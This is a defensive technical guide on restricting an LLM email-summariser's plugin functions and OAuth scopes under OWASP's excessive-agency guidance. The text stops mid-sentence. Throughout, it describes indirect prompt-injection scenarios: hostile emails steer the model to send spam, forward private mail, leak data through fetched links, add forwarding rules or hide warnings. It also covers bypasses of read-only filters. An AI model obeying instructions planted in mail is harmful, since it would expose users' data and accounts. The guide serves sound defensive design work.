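# Restricting what an LLM plugin can do: the case of an email summariser

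## How an email summariser works and how it can be turned against its user

An email summariser is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to condense the messages in a person's mailbox. An LLM by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox. Developers give it that ability through a plugin, which is ordinary software that connects the model to an outside service. Vendors also call plugins extensions, connectors, tool servers or skills. Each operation a plugin offers the model, such as "search messages", "read message", "send message" or "delete message", is called a function.

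An email summariser only needs to read mail, but the plugin a developer chooses for it may do much more. Auth0, a company that sells login and authorisation software, describes a summariser that can also delete and send mail as the first risk in its guide *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks*. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, has used much the same example since 2023 and calls the weakness excessive agency. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* applies the term to any case in which unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from a model can lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model malfunction.

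### One request, step by step

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop on a user's behalf. One of their examples is a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the result to a file. The request "summarise today's mail" follows the same course:

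1. The user types the request. The summariser's software places it in the model's input, after standing instructions that the developer wrote.
2. The software adds the plugin's list of functions, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it accepts. Many plugins supply this list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services.
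3. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request to run one function with particular arguments: here, "search messages" with today's date. A tool call is still only text. Nothing happens in the mailbox until other software acts on it.
4. The plugin converts the call into a request to the mail provider and attaches an access token, the credential that the provider issued when the user connected the account. The token carries certain permissions, and the provider compares the request with them.
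5. The provider returns the messages, and the software appends their text to the model's input.
6. The model processes the longer input. It may issue a further tool call, for instance to fetch the rest of a long thread, or it may write the summary.

The user gives one instruction at the start. The model writes every later tool call after processing whatever the mailbox contains. The mail provider cannot tell a request the user wanted from one the user would have refused, because both arrive with the same valid token.

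Text written by strangers enters the model's input when the email provider returns the user's messages. Anyone who knows the user's address can add text to that input by sending an email, without a password or any contact with the summariser.

### Why the model cannot reliably separate mail from instructions

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. (In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the prompt.) The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which a website visitor types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

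Language models have no equivalent, as Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, a software-security vendor. Instructions and data share one channel, the context window, which is the text the model takes as input. Each countermeasure therefore makes a successful injection less likely but does not rule it out. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of LLM risks, recalled in the same article that prompt injection at first seemed comparable to SQL injection, a problem that enough care would largely prevent. He now considers that assumption false. Developers train models to give some sources of instructions more weight than others, a method known as Instruction Hierarchy, but Christodorescu and colleagues consider the resulting separation probabilistic at best.

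They also point out that users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds along the way, a difficulty that better labelling would not remove. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent opens the issue, finds that it depends on another one, and summarises both. Text on the page has changed the task, to the user's benefit. Emails often contain such text too. A colleague who writes "ignore my earlier message, the meeting is at four" has sent an instruction that should change the summary. They distinguish such instructions from attacks by where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have poor information about where an instruction came from.

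An attacker can still succeed against a model that resists most attacks. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a hypothetical guard that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, and note that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If each hostile email had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Email costs almost nothing to send, and attackers can improve their odds by searching for wordings that work.

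### OWASP's scenario in its two versions

In the 2023 scenario from OWASP's *LLM08*, a developer wants a personal assistant to summarise incoming mail. The assistant needs to read messages, but the plugin the developer chooses can also send them. An attacker emails the user. When the assistant next fetches mail, the attacker's message enters the model's input and induces the model to call "send message". The plugin attaches the user's token, the provider accepts it, and spam goes out from the user's account.

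The attacker can find out what the plugin can do. Its list of functions is part of what OWASP now calls hidden context, which is material that the model receives and the user does not see. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover it.

OWASP's 2025 version has the same developer, plugin and hostile email, but the model now scans the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker's address. This harm is more serious for the user, and it changes how useful several defences are.

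The 2023 attack sends spam using only the "send message" function, which a summariser doesn't need, so removing that function would have prevented the attack altogether. The 2025 attack steals mail, and also uses the search-and-read function, which a summariser can't work without. Removing "send message" stops the stolen information from leaving, but the hostile email can still influence what the model searches for and reads. OWASP recommends rate limiting in both versions as a way to reduce the damage. This works well against spam, which depends on volume, but much less well against theft, because a single outgoing message can hold the contents of many.

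OWASP also narrowed its general advice on human approval, from requiring a person to approve "all actions" before the system takes them in 2023 to requiring approval only for "high-impact actions" in 2025. Read literally, the 2023 wording would have made the user confirm every search, which would defeat the purpose of a summariser. The 2025 wording is workable, but the first half of the 2025 attack could probably still happen without the user's approval, because few developers would class reading an inbox as high-impact in a program built to do that.

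The scenario is hypothetical, but attacks of the same general kind have happened. Christodorescu and colleagues examine 11 attacks on real agent systems, including one that extracted data through Microsoft Copilot. They class that attack as a violation of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the authority its task requires.

### The three root causes

OWASP traces excessive agency to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy, and pairs each with a remedy for the mailbox scenario.

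The excess functionality was the send function. OWASP's remedy is a plugin whose only functions are for reading mail. With such a plugin, the list shown to the model would have contained no way to send. The hostile email might still have induced the model to write a call to "send message", but the software would have had no function of that name to run. Other excess functionality is less visible. A developer may try out a plugin, settle on a better one and leave the first connected. Or a plugin may offer an open-ended function, such as one that runs any command on the computer, when the task needs only one specific operation. A mail plugin that can pass arbitrary requests to the mail provider could send mail without any function called "send". The first practical step in restricting the summariser is to decide which functions it needs.

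The plugin in the scenario had excessive permissions because the mail provider allowed its token to be used for sending mail. OWASP recommends that the user connect the account through OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access, with a read-only scope (OAuth's term for a permission). The provider would then have refused to send a message even if the model had called "send message" and the plugin had passed the request on. This protection holds even if the plugin's code is faulty or its developer later adds functions.

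OWASP also warns against plugins that serve one user through a privileged account with access to everyone's files. If a company ran its summariser on a single administrative credential that opened all employees' mailboxes, a hostile email to one employee might lead the model to search everyone else's mail. Making the credential read-only would not prevent this.

Excessive autonomy here means that the plugin sent the message without anyone reviewing it. If the user had been required to review each draft and press "send", they could have caught a message full of private information and addressed to a stranger. This defence depends on the user's attention, whereas the narrower plugin and the narrower token work whether or not anyone is watching. OWASP joins the three remedies with "and/or", and any one of them could have stopped the forwarding. But a summariser never needs to send mail, so it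 gains nothing from an approval step for outgoing mail. Approval is better kept for tools whose job includes sending or deleting mail.

None of this requires an attacker. OWASP lists hallucination, in which a model produces false or invented output, among the common triggers of excessive agency, and attributes it to badly designed but innocent prompts or to a poorly performing model. If a user writes "get rid of the newsletters", meaning that the summary should leave them out, a model with a delete function may remove them from the mailbox. If a model that can only read mail misreads the request in the same way, it produces a summary without newsletters, which is what the user wanted.

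### Whether later guidance has changed the advice

OWASP published a new edition of its LLM list in August 2026 and moved excessive agency from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the three root causes are the same, and the recommended mitigations still include minimising the model's tools and their functionality and permissions. In a passage reproduced in a security vendor's commentary, Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP now urges developers to give up on building a model that nobody can fool and to design the surrounding system so that a fooled model breaks nothing important. For the developer of a summariser, this changes the tone of the advice more than its substance, because the 2025 entry already recommended that downstream systems, such as the mail provider, decide whether to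 allow an action rather than leaving the decision to the model.

The new ranking is based on more evidence than earlier versions. OWASP collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and found 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The results made up a quarter of the ranking's weight, and practitioners' votes made up the rest. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury says the votes and the incidents agreed most clearly on excessive agency. Bargury co-founded Zenity, which sells security controls for agents, so he has a commercial interest in the finding, but Invicti gives the same account.

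Voters ranked prompt injection first, but the incident record alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard against injection, so that few clean cases reach public databases. That may be correct, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried or victims seldom noticed, and we can't tell from the count which explanation is right. The incident record more firmly supports the concern about models' own mistakes. Misinformation, OWASP's category for false or misleading output, ranked far higher there than in the vote. OWASP's concern includes wrong answers that drive tool calls and so lead to wrong actions.

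OWASP (2025) also released a separate list for agents on 10 December 2025. The older list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that use tools and carry memory from one session to the next. A summariser that calls functions in a loop is near the border between the two, and Invicti advises anyone in that position to use both lists. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes the first two agentic entries as the hijacking of an agent's goal through injected instructions and the misuse of legitimate tools, both of which occur in the mailbox scenario. The list also introduces a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as granting an agent only the autonomy that safe, bounded tasks require. Least privilege and human oversight remain among the mitigations, so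 a developer who followed the 2025 advice on mail plugins would not have to reverse any of it.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, argued to ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system's agency limits its capacity to find and close its own security gaps. He added that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh each time it runs. His first point has some force for systems whose work includes repairing software, but little for a summariser, which has no repairs to make and would not make them by sending email. A read-only permission avoids the second problem because it limits the effects of whatever the model does, even if nobody predicted it.

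### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The reasoning behind OWASP's remedies is older than language models. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975), a survey of how shared computers can keep their users' information apart. They wrote that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and they compared it to the military rule of "need-to-know". They added that if few programs hold a privilege, investigators have fewer to examine when someone misuses it. Giving a summariser a read-only token brings both benefits. The summariser cannot delete anything by mistake, and a user who finds strange messages in the "sent" folder can rule it out as the cause.

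The principle is harder to apply to agents than to conventional software. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with Android apps, which generally have a single purpose, so the developer can fix the list of permissions and show it to the user at installation. An agent that accepts any request has no fixed purpose, and the authority it needs changes with each task. A dedicated summariser is closer to the app, because its developer knows the job beforehand and can set the permissions once.

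Norm Hardy supplied the other idea in a short 1988 article, "The Confused Deputy". He described a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, on a commercial system that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The system's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let customers name a file to receive debugging information, and one customer, who had no right to alter the billing file, gave its name. Because the compiler did have permission to write to that file, the operating system allowed the request, and the compiler wrote over the billing records.

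Nobody had broken into anything, and the compiler had worked as its programmers intended. Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and the operators, and could not keep track of which one it was using for which purpose. OWASP includes an article on the confused deputy among the references for its 2025 entry, and the summariser is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds the user's authority over the mailbox. The attacker has none, but can supply text that the summariser acts on, and the mail provider receives only a valid token. The summariser is, if anything, easier to confuse, because Hardy's customer had to find a place where the compiler accepted a file name, whereas a model may follow instructions in any sentence of any message.

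Hardy's preferred solution was to tie authority to each request. A customer would give the compiler a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. An ordinary mail token, by contrast, applies to every request the plugin makes, whoever prompted the model to make it. Least privilege limits what a confused summariser can do with the token. A read-only summariser cannot send spam or delete mail, but it is still a deputy with authority to read the user's messages, and a stranger's email can influence how it uses that authority.

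## Deciding which functions the summariser needs

It is easier to start from the summariser's job than from the plugin's list of functions, because a developer who starts from the list has to find reasons to remove things. The developer writes the summariser's purpose in one sentence, lists the operations it requires, and adds another only if someone can point to the words in the sentence that call for it. The sentence could be: "Each morning, show the user a summary of the unread messages that reached the inbox in the past 24 hours."

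The exact wording of the purpose matters because a looser one, such as "help the user with email", would justify almost any function a mail plugin could have. "Inbox" excludes the archive and the sent folder, "past 24 hours" excludes old mail, and "show" means the summary appears in the application and need not go out as an email. Developers who connect to Gmail have to think about purpose anyway, because Google lets an application request Gmail permissions only for use cases it has approved.

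A function can be relevant to email but unnecessary for a summary. *ToolMenuBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for choosing which functions to show a model, includes Causal Minimal Tool Filtering, which exposes only the functions that the current step needs. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives the test behind this method, which a function passes only if it is causally necessary to move from the current state towards the goal. When a daily summary begins, the model lacks only the text of the messages, so only functions that supply that text pass the test.

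Ready-made plugins offer far more than that. Microsoft's *Work IQ Mail reference (preview)* documents a mail plugin with ten functions, of which three only read and seven write, change, send or delete messages. The extra functions can also be on by default. Gumloop sells software for building agents, and when a customer adds an integration, every function in it is active until someone turns it off, according to the company's *How to Restrict Which Tools an Integration Can Use in Your Agent*.

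### Twelve operations and what each is worth

The table applies the test to operations that mail plugins offer or developers might add. The last column covers both hostile emails that steer the model and the model's own mistakes.

| Operation | Does a daily summary need it? | What goes wrong without it | What an attacker or a mistaken model could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List messages | Yes | The model has nothing to summarise. | Learn who writes to the user, when and about what. |
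| Read a body | Yes | The summary rests on subject lines and a few opening words. | Obtain private text and login codes. A hostile body can also steer the model. |
| Read attachments | No, though some users will want it | The summary mentions an attached invoice but not the amount. | Obtain contracts or payslips. A long document can also hide instructions. |
| Search the archive | No | The summary can't explain a reference to an old message. | Look for passwords and bank details across years of mail. |
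| Mark as read | No | Summarised messages stay unread. | Make the user overlook a fraud warning. |
| Label | No | Messages stay unsorted. | Move messages out of sight, in Gmail even to the trash. |
| Draft | No | The user writes replies without help. | Leave a misleading reply for the user to send. |
| Send | No | The summary appears in the application instead of arriving by email. | Send spam, or send private mail to a stranger. |
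| Forward | No | The user forwards messages by hand. | Pass on a whole message with its attachments. |
| Delete | No | Unwanted mail stays in the mailbox. | Destroy records, or remove the evidence of another attack. |
| Create a forwarding rule | No | Nothing. | Copy future mail to an outside address, even after the user disconnects the summariser. |
| Fetch a link | No | A newsletter that consists of a link gets a thin summary. | Send data out inside a web address, or bring in more hostile text. |

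The two operations that pass still let hostile instructions in. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) also points out this risk, which applies to any inbox. The developer accepts it for message bodies because a useful summary needs them. Attachments carry the same risk, but most daily summaries don't need their contents.

A function can do more than its name suggests. The plugin in Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* can read, draft and label mail, but has no function for sending or deleting it. However, Gmail also uses labels to record where a message is and whether the user has opened it. Google's *MCP Reference* lists INBOX, TRASH, SPAM and UNREAD among the labels that a model can use, so a labelling function can apparently put a message in the trash. Google's setup guide warns that hidden instructions in an email could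 allow an attacker to modify, steal or delete data. Microsoft's "updateMessage" can change a message's subject and body, among other properties.

A function that creates forwarding rules deserves the most suspicion because a rule works inside the mail provider and keeps copying messages whether or not the summariser is running. Some plugins give models access to such settings. Metorial, an integration company, offers a Gmail plugin with one function that manages mail filters, forwarding addresses and automatic replies, and another that can permanently delete messages in batches.

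Fetching a link also sends information, because the web address itself can contain data. If a hostile email gets the model to request an address on the attacker's site with a stolen password at the end, the password appears in the site's logs. Removing "send" but keeping "fetch a link" would therefore still let an attacker extract the user's mail. OWASP advises developers not to give a system a function that fetches web addresses if the system doesn't need it.

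### Functions that developers add without needing them

A summariser can usually do without a "mark as read" function, even though the user has seen the gist of the messages. The usual requirement is to avoid summarising the same message twice, and the summariser's own software can do that by storing the identifiers of the messages it has covered, without altering the mailbox. If the model could mark messages as read, a hostile email could use it to hide another message, which would no longer stand out in the inbox and would be left out of a summary of unread mail.

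Developers usually include drafting to prepare for a later feature. A draft is safer than a sent message as long as only the user can send it, as in Google's plugin. Microsoft's mail plugin has both "createMessage", which writes a draft, and "sendDraft", so a developer who hides only "sendMail" still leaves the model able to send mail.

Full-archive search helps when a new message refers to an old one, but it also lets a program meant to handle one day's mail read everything. Microsoft's version searches attachments as well as subjects and bodies. If users do miss the context, the developer can return the last few messages of each thread that received mail that day. This covers most references to earlier mail without letting the model search for words like "password".

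Individual functions, like whole plugins, can be left over from development. Examples are a "send test message" function and one that prints a raw message for debugging. Reviewers are likely to forget such functions because nobody made a decision to keep them.

A developer may have reasons to include some of these functions from the start. Adding one later requires a new release and more testing, and the developer may have to ask every user to reconnect the mailbox and approve more access. Users may abandon a product that keeps asking for access, and a team that expects to ship a reply feature next month may not want to do the work twice.

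Most of that burden, however, falls on the developer, and only once, when the feature exists. An unused function puts users at risk every day, even if the feature it was meant for never ships. Users also learn from a second approval request that a program that used to only read their mail can now write it. A generous list also costs more to run. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, developers pay for the text of every function definition, and that text takes up part of the model's limited context. For accuracy, OpenAI recommends fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though it calls the number a soft suggestion.

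### Narrow functions and open-ended ones

A short list of functions can still grant a great deal of authority. Microsoft has a second plugin in the same family that also has ten functions, but it reaches calendars, chats and other Microsoft 365 data as well as mail. According to Microsoft's *Work IQ MCP tool reference (preview)*, its functions have general names such as "fetch", "delete_entity" and "do_action", and the model supplies a path that identifies what to act on. For example, "fetch" reads mail when given the path for the user's messages, and "do_action" sends mail when given the path for sending it. Two other functions let the model look up which paths exist and what data they take.

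Microsoft gives three reasons for this design. New kinds of data add paths without changing the list of functions, which Microsoft sums up as "Fewer tools, more paths". The model looks up the format of a request when it needs it, so thousands of definitions don't fill its input. An organisation can control access by adjusting the rules on each path and method. This is a reasonable trade-off for a general assistant that may have to answer any question about a person's work.

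It is a bad one for a summariser. By default the plugin allows every path that begins with "/me/", which covers both reading the user's messages and sending new ones, so the developer would have to write and maintain rules that block everything except one kind of request. Such rules are easy to get wrong. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2626* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a plugin that runs queries on Neo4j databases. The plugin had a read-only mode, but certain procedures could get past the check and change data until the maintainers strengthened it in version 0.6.0. OSV rates the severity as low, but anyone who writes a filter for open-ended requests has to foresee every form a harmful request could take. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, written for Android developers, recommends simple functions that each do one specific thing.

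A narrow function for the summariser might look like this:

```
function get_todays_unread_messages():       # the model supplies no arguments
    found = mail_api.list(
        account        = signed_in_user,     # taken from the login session
        folder         = "inbox",
        unread_only    = true,
        received_after = now() - 24 hours,
        order          = newest_first)

    messages = []
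    for m in first 50 of found:
        text = redact(plain_text(m.body))
        messages.add(m.sender, m.subject, m.time,
                     first 4,000 characters of text,
                     names of m.attachments)

    return messages, count(found)
```

The developer has fixed the account, folder, time window and maximum count in code, and the model decides only whether to call the function. For reliability, OpenAI likewise advises against making a model fill in arguments that the program already has. In its example, the program already has the order number from the customer's selection, so it gives the model a "submit_refund" function with no parameters and adds the number itself. OpenAI also suggests combining functions that always run in sequence, and the pseudocode does this by listing messages and reading their bodies in one function.

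Fixed arguments also stop an attacker from influencing what the model reads. The attacker in OWASP's 2025 scenario would keep that influence even if the plugin had no "send message" function. With fixed arguments, however persuasive the attacker's email is, the model can only call the same function again and get much the same messages back. But the day's mail is still in the model's input, and the attacker's email can still distort the summary.

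Enforcing the format of a call would not give the same protection. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls conform to the function's definition, and recommends that developers always use it. But if the definition includes a free-text search field, a search for "bank password" still conforms. Strict mode is useful once the developer has removed that field.

Models also tend to put too much information into the arguments they control. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B on 20 everyday requests containing personal details, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. Between 81% and 88% of the resulting tool calls included sensitive information that the function didn't need. Telling the models to minimise such information and giving them examples only reduced this to between 36% and 76%. Asked to email a manager about a day off,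 all three models mentioned the user's anxiety and panic attacks. These models are old now and newer ones may do better, but a function with no arguments avoids the problem whichever model calls it.

The cap of 50 messages would let an attacker keep a bank's warning out of the summary by sending 50 trivial emails after it. The function therefore also returns the number of messages it found, and ordinary code can add a line such as "70 further messages not summarised" below the model's text. The model should not write this line, because a hostile email could cause it to leave the line out.

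Compared with Microsoft's mail plugin, the change in the list is large:

| Before: functions in Microsoft's mail plugin | After: functions in the summariser's plugin |
|---|---|
| searchMessages, getMessage | get_todays_unread_messages |
| listSent | none |
| createMessage, updateMessage | none |
| reply, replyAll, sendDraft, sendMail | none |
| deleteMessage | none |

The summariser may not need any functions. If it always runs at seven in the morning, a timer can start the program, ordinary code can fetch the messages, and the model can receive them as text. A function is worth having only when the model must decide whether to fetch mail, for example in a chat where the user may ask about something else. Emailing the summary doesn't require a "send" function either, because code can send the finished text to the user's own address through a separate mail service.

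### Limiting what the function returns

A read function also needs limits on its output, because a hostile message can try to make use of whatever it returns.

The first decision is whether the summariser needs message bodies or only headers. In Google's plugin, the search function returns the sender, recipients, subject and a snippet of each message, and the model must call another function to get a full body. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* also describes a setting that leaves out the subject and snippet. A developer could use this separation to offer a cheaper, more private digest that lists senders and subjects, and open bodies only for senders in the user's address book. This would reduce the text the model reads from strangers but not eliminate it, because senders also write the subject lines.

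Microsoft's general plugin returns 25 items per request by default, and the model can ask for up to 100. The plugin also blocks the parameters that would let a model skip ahead to later pages, which prevents the simplest way of copying a whole mailbox. But the maximum applies to each request, so a model that can choose its own date range may be able to collect the rest over several requests. The pseudocode fixes the date range, so repeated calls return no additional emails.

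The function can return only the names of attachments. A name like "Invoice-March.pdf" is enough for the user to learn from the summary that an invoice has arrived. If the developer decides that users need the contents, they can extract plain text from a few common file types, up to a set length. They should treat this as a new operation with its own row in the table.

Redaction means removing sensitive details from the text before the model receives it. Login codes and password-reset links are the best candidates because a summary never needs them, an attacker could use them immediately, and they tend to follow recognisable patterns. The pseudocode redacts each message before shortening it, since shortening could cut a code or link in half and leave a fragment that the software doesn't recognise.

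Automatic redaction works less well for personal information in general. Li and Xu built a program that sits between an agent and its functions and rewrites the arguments of each call. It can remove a detail, make it more general (a city in place of a street address), substitute an artificial value or truncate a number. In tests on 307 calls, it reduced privacy exposure by 81% to 92% on the researchers' own measure. This measure weights each needless detail by its sensitivity and by how much the user can trust the service that receives it. But the program's detector found only 43% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and 70% of locations. An optional language-processing component raised detection of direct identifiers to 74%. Some details match no pattern. For example, the name of a cancer hospital reveals a probable diagnosis without containing any medical term.

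Li and Xu measured outgoing arguments, which are short and have labelled fields. Email bodies are longer and less regular, so a summariser's developer shouldn't count on better results. Leaving out a field removes everything in it, including what a detector would have missed, so it makes sense to cut fields, dates and attachments first and then redact what is left.

### Three ways to remove the other functions

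The developer can write a small plugin, hide functions of a larger one, or put a filtering layer in front of it.

Writing a small plugin matches OWASP's recommendation most closely because its code doesn't contain the unwanted functions, so the agent can't call them and no setting can restore them. The developer has to update the plugin when the mail provider changes its interface, and is responsible for any bugs. For instance, a mistake in how the plugin identifies the signed-in user could return someone else's mail. The small plugin also doesn't restrict other plugins connected to the same agent. If one of them can fetch web pages, mail could again leak through a link. For a summariser with one function, the maintenance is modest and a small plugin is usually the best choice.

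Hiding functions takes much less work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets owners of business accounts restrict, across the organisation, what a connected service can do. Its first example is allowing Claude to search and summarise email but not send it. Individual users can't override the restriction. greatliontech's *google-mcp*, an open-source plugin that covers sending, filters and the trash, has a read-only switch and others that enable or disable functions. GitHub, the code-hosting site, lets developers select functions in its plugin individually or in groups, and enables three groups by default. Since January 2026, the plugin has also automatically filtered its functions by the permissions of the user's token (GitHub, 2026).

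The hidden functions remain in the plugin, and whether anything can still call them depends on how its developers wrote the restriction. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026) describes a plugin for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many computers. Three settings, including a read-only mode, removed functions from the list the plugin sent to clients, but the plugin still ran any function that a client called by name. OSV rates the fault 8.8 out of 10, and the maintainers corrected it in version 3.6.0. In Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026), an engineer at a Japanese IT company tested GitHub's plugin in July 2026. The engineer started it in read-only mode and called a hidden function that creates repositories, and the plugin rejected the call as an unknown function. The engineer also found in the code that the filter relies on a flag that GitHub's programmers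 set by hand for each function, so one wrong flag would let through a function that changes data.

Another drawback of read-only modes for the summariser is that they keep every function that reads. In Microsoft's mail plugin, such a mode would leave full search and the sent folder available. The developer should list the functions to keep rather than those to remove, so that a function added in an update stays off until someone has considered it.

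A filtering layer is separate software that receives each tool call before the plugin does and passes on only those the developer has allowed. It suits a plugin that the developer can't modify, and one layer can cover several plugins. It can also check arguments and trim the data that comes back. It is effective only if every call passes through it. GitLab's *GHSA-g53w-w6mj-hrpp* (2026) reports a critical fault in one such gateway that let some requests reach the plugins unfiltered. A filter can also miss functions added after it runs. GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, an agent program, filtered its core functions according to the operator's policy and could then add functions from bundled plugins to the list, so prohibited functions could remain available. *ToolMenuBench* cautions that its kind of filtering does not replace authorisation checks, confirmation steps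 or audit logs.

None of the three methods changes the access token. If the token still permits sending and deleting, a fault in the plugin or a forgotten function can cause emails to be sent or deleted, and a thief who copies the token can do both, no matter how short the list of functions the model receives.

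## Choosing permissions on the mail account

The mail provider doesn't receive the plugin's list of functions, so removing "send" from that list doesn't stop a faulty plugin or a thief from using a token that still permits sending. Tokens sometimes end up in log files and backups, and a thief who finds one can send mail as the user with a single web request, without using the plugin or the model.

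Some applications also store one credential per user and share it among all their plugins. If someone later adds a calendar plugin that can email invitations, an attacker could use a hostile email to send mail through it, even though the summariser's own plugin can't send mail. With a read-only token, the provider would refuse the request in all these cases.

### How a user grants a permission

Under OAuth, connecting a mailbox takes three steps:

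1. The summariser sends the user's browser to a page that the mail provider runs. The link identifies the application and lists the scopes it wants.
2. The user signs in on that page, so the summariser never learns the password. The provider then shows what the application is asking for.
3. If the user agrees, the provider sends the browser back with a short-lived code, which the summariser's server exchanges for an access token limited to the granted scopes.

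The developer chooses the scopes before the user sees anything, and users get few chances to correct them later. Li, Tian and Jin (2026) point out in *OAuthHub* that after consent the data passes directly between the provider and the application, so users have little control over when the application fetches it. They also report that most providers let an application's access lapse only after six months without use, and that a few never do. Under either policy, a summariser that runs every morning will not lose its access through disuse.

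If a developer narrows the scopes after launch, old tokens keep the permissions that users originally granted. The developer should also revoke those tokens and ask users to connect again.

### What Gmail and Outlook offer

Google lists 14 scopes for Gmail and advises developers to choose the narrowest one possible. Applications reach Outlook mail through Microsoft Graph, an interface to Microsoft 365 data. Microsoft gives the same advice and warns that users may refuse an application that asks for too much. According to Microsoft's *permissions overview*, "Read" in the name of a Graph permission covers read operations only, while "ReadWrite" also covers creating, updating and deleting.

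| Permission | What it allows | Is it enough to summarise message bodies? |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, but not bodies | No |
| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings | Yes |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send mail | No |
| gmail.send | Send mail | No |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose, send, label and trash mail, but not delete it permanently | Yes, with powers the task doesn't need |
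| Gmail full access | All of the above, plus permanent deletion | Yes, with powers the task doesn't need |
| Mail.ReadBasic | Read mail except bodies, previews and attachments | No |
| Mail.Read | Read mail | Yes |
| Mail.ReadWrite | Read, create, update and delete mail, but not send it | Yes, with powers the task doesn't need |
| Mail.Send | Send mail as the user | No |

A summariser that reads bodies should therefore request gmail.readonly or Mail.Read, and no other mailbox permission. The digest of senders and subjects could use gmail.metadata or Mail.ReadBasic instead. *Mail.ReadBasic*, a page by Merill on an independent reference site, says that the Mail.ReadBasic permission leaves out the preview text as well as the body. An application with gmail.metadata can't use Gmail's search syntax, so the digest's code would have to find unread inbox mail by its labels and check the dates itself.

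Every Gmail scope that lets an application create a draft also lets it send one. A plugin that drafts Gmail replies therefore holds a token that allows sending them, even if the plugin has no send function. Microsoft uses separate permissions for drafting and sending. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* describes a plugin that requests Mail.ReadWrite to read mail and save drafts, but leaves out Mail.Send so that only the user can send. However, Mail.ReadWrite also lets the plugin delete mail.

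An application needs a separate scope, gmail.settings.basic, to create Gmail filters, including ones that forward mail to another address. "Full access" to Gmail doesn't include changing the user's filters. The developer should ask why a plugin for summarising mail requests that separate scope.

Older mail protocols tend to require the widest permissions. Google's *Restricted Scopes* notes that any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3, the protocols mail programs have used for decades to fetch and send messages, requires the full-access scope. A plugin that reads Gmail through IMAP therefore needs a token that can delete everything, even if it never deletes anything. Microsoft's permission for POP similarly gives an application the same access to mailboxes as the signed-in user, and it doesn't require an administrator's consent. A plugin that uses the provider's newer interface can work with a narrower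 token.

Google also classes its scopes as non-sensitive, sensitive or restricted, and reviews applications for the higher classes more strictly. The scopes gmail.readonly, gmail.metadata, gmail.modify and full access are all restricted, while gmail.send is only sensitive. The classes largely reflect how much of the user's data a scope exposes, so they are a poor guide to the damage an application could do. A developer who chose scopes by class would conclude that sending mail as the user is safer than reading subject lines. Google requires a security assessment if an application stores restricted data on servers or transmits it. This requirement probably applies to any summariser that passes mail to a hosted model, and asking for broader access than gmail.readonly wouldn't avoid it.

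A product with a narrower purpose may not need standing access to the mailbox. Google has scopes that let add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail, view messages only while the user is running the add-on. These scopes would suit a button that summarises the message on the screen. They don't permit listing the mailbox, so a summary prepared at seven in the morning can't rely on them.

### Counting what a permission allows

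A definition helps to compare permissions more exactly than their names allow. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, starts from the tables in which providers state which operations each permission authorises. If M(s) is the set of operations that permission s authorises, then the authority footprint of a set of permissions F is everything that its members authorise between them:

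A(F) = ⋃ M(s), taken over every s in F

A task T is also a set of operations. F is sufficient for the task when T ⊆ A(F), that is, when the footprint includes every operation the task needs. The task never uses the remaining operations, A(F) \ T, but a thief or a model acting in error could. F is minimal if no other sufficient set has a footprint strictly inside A(F).

On Gmail, the summariser's task is T = {messages.list, messages.get}, because it lists the day's messages and then fetches them. Google's *Gmail API*, a machine-readable description of the interface, lists 79 methods and names the scopes that authorise each one. Counting the methods in the revision of January 2023 gives these footprints:

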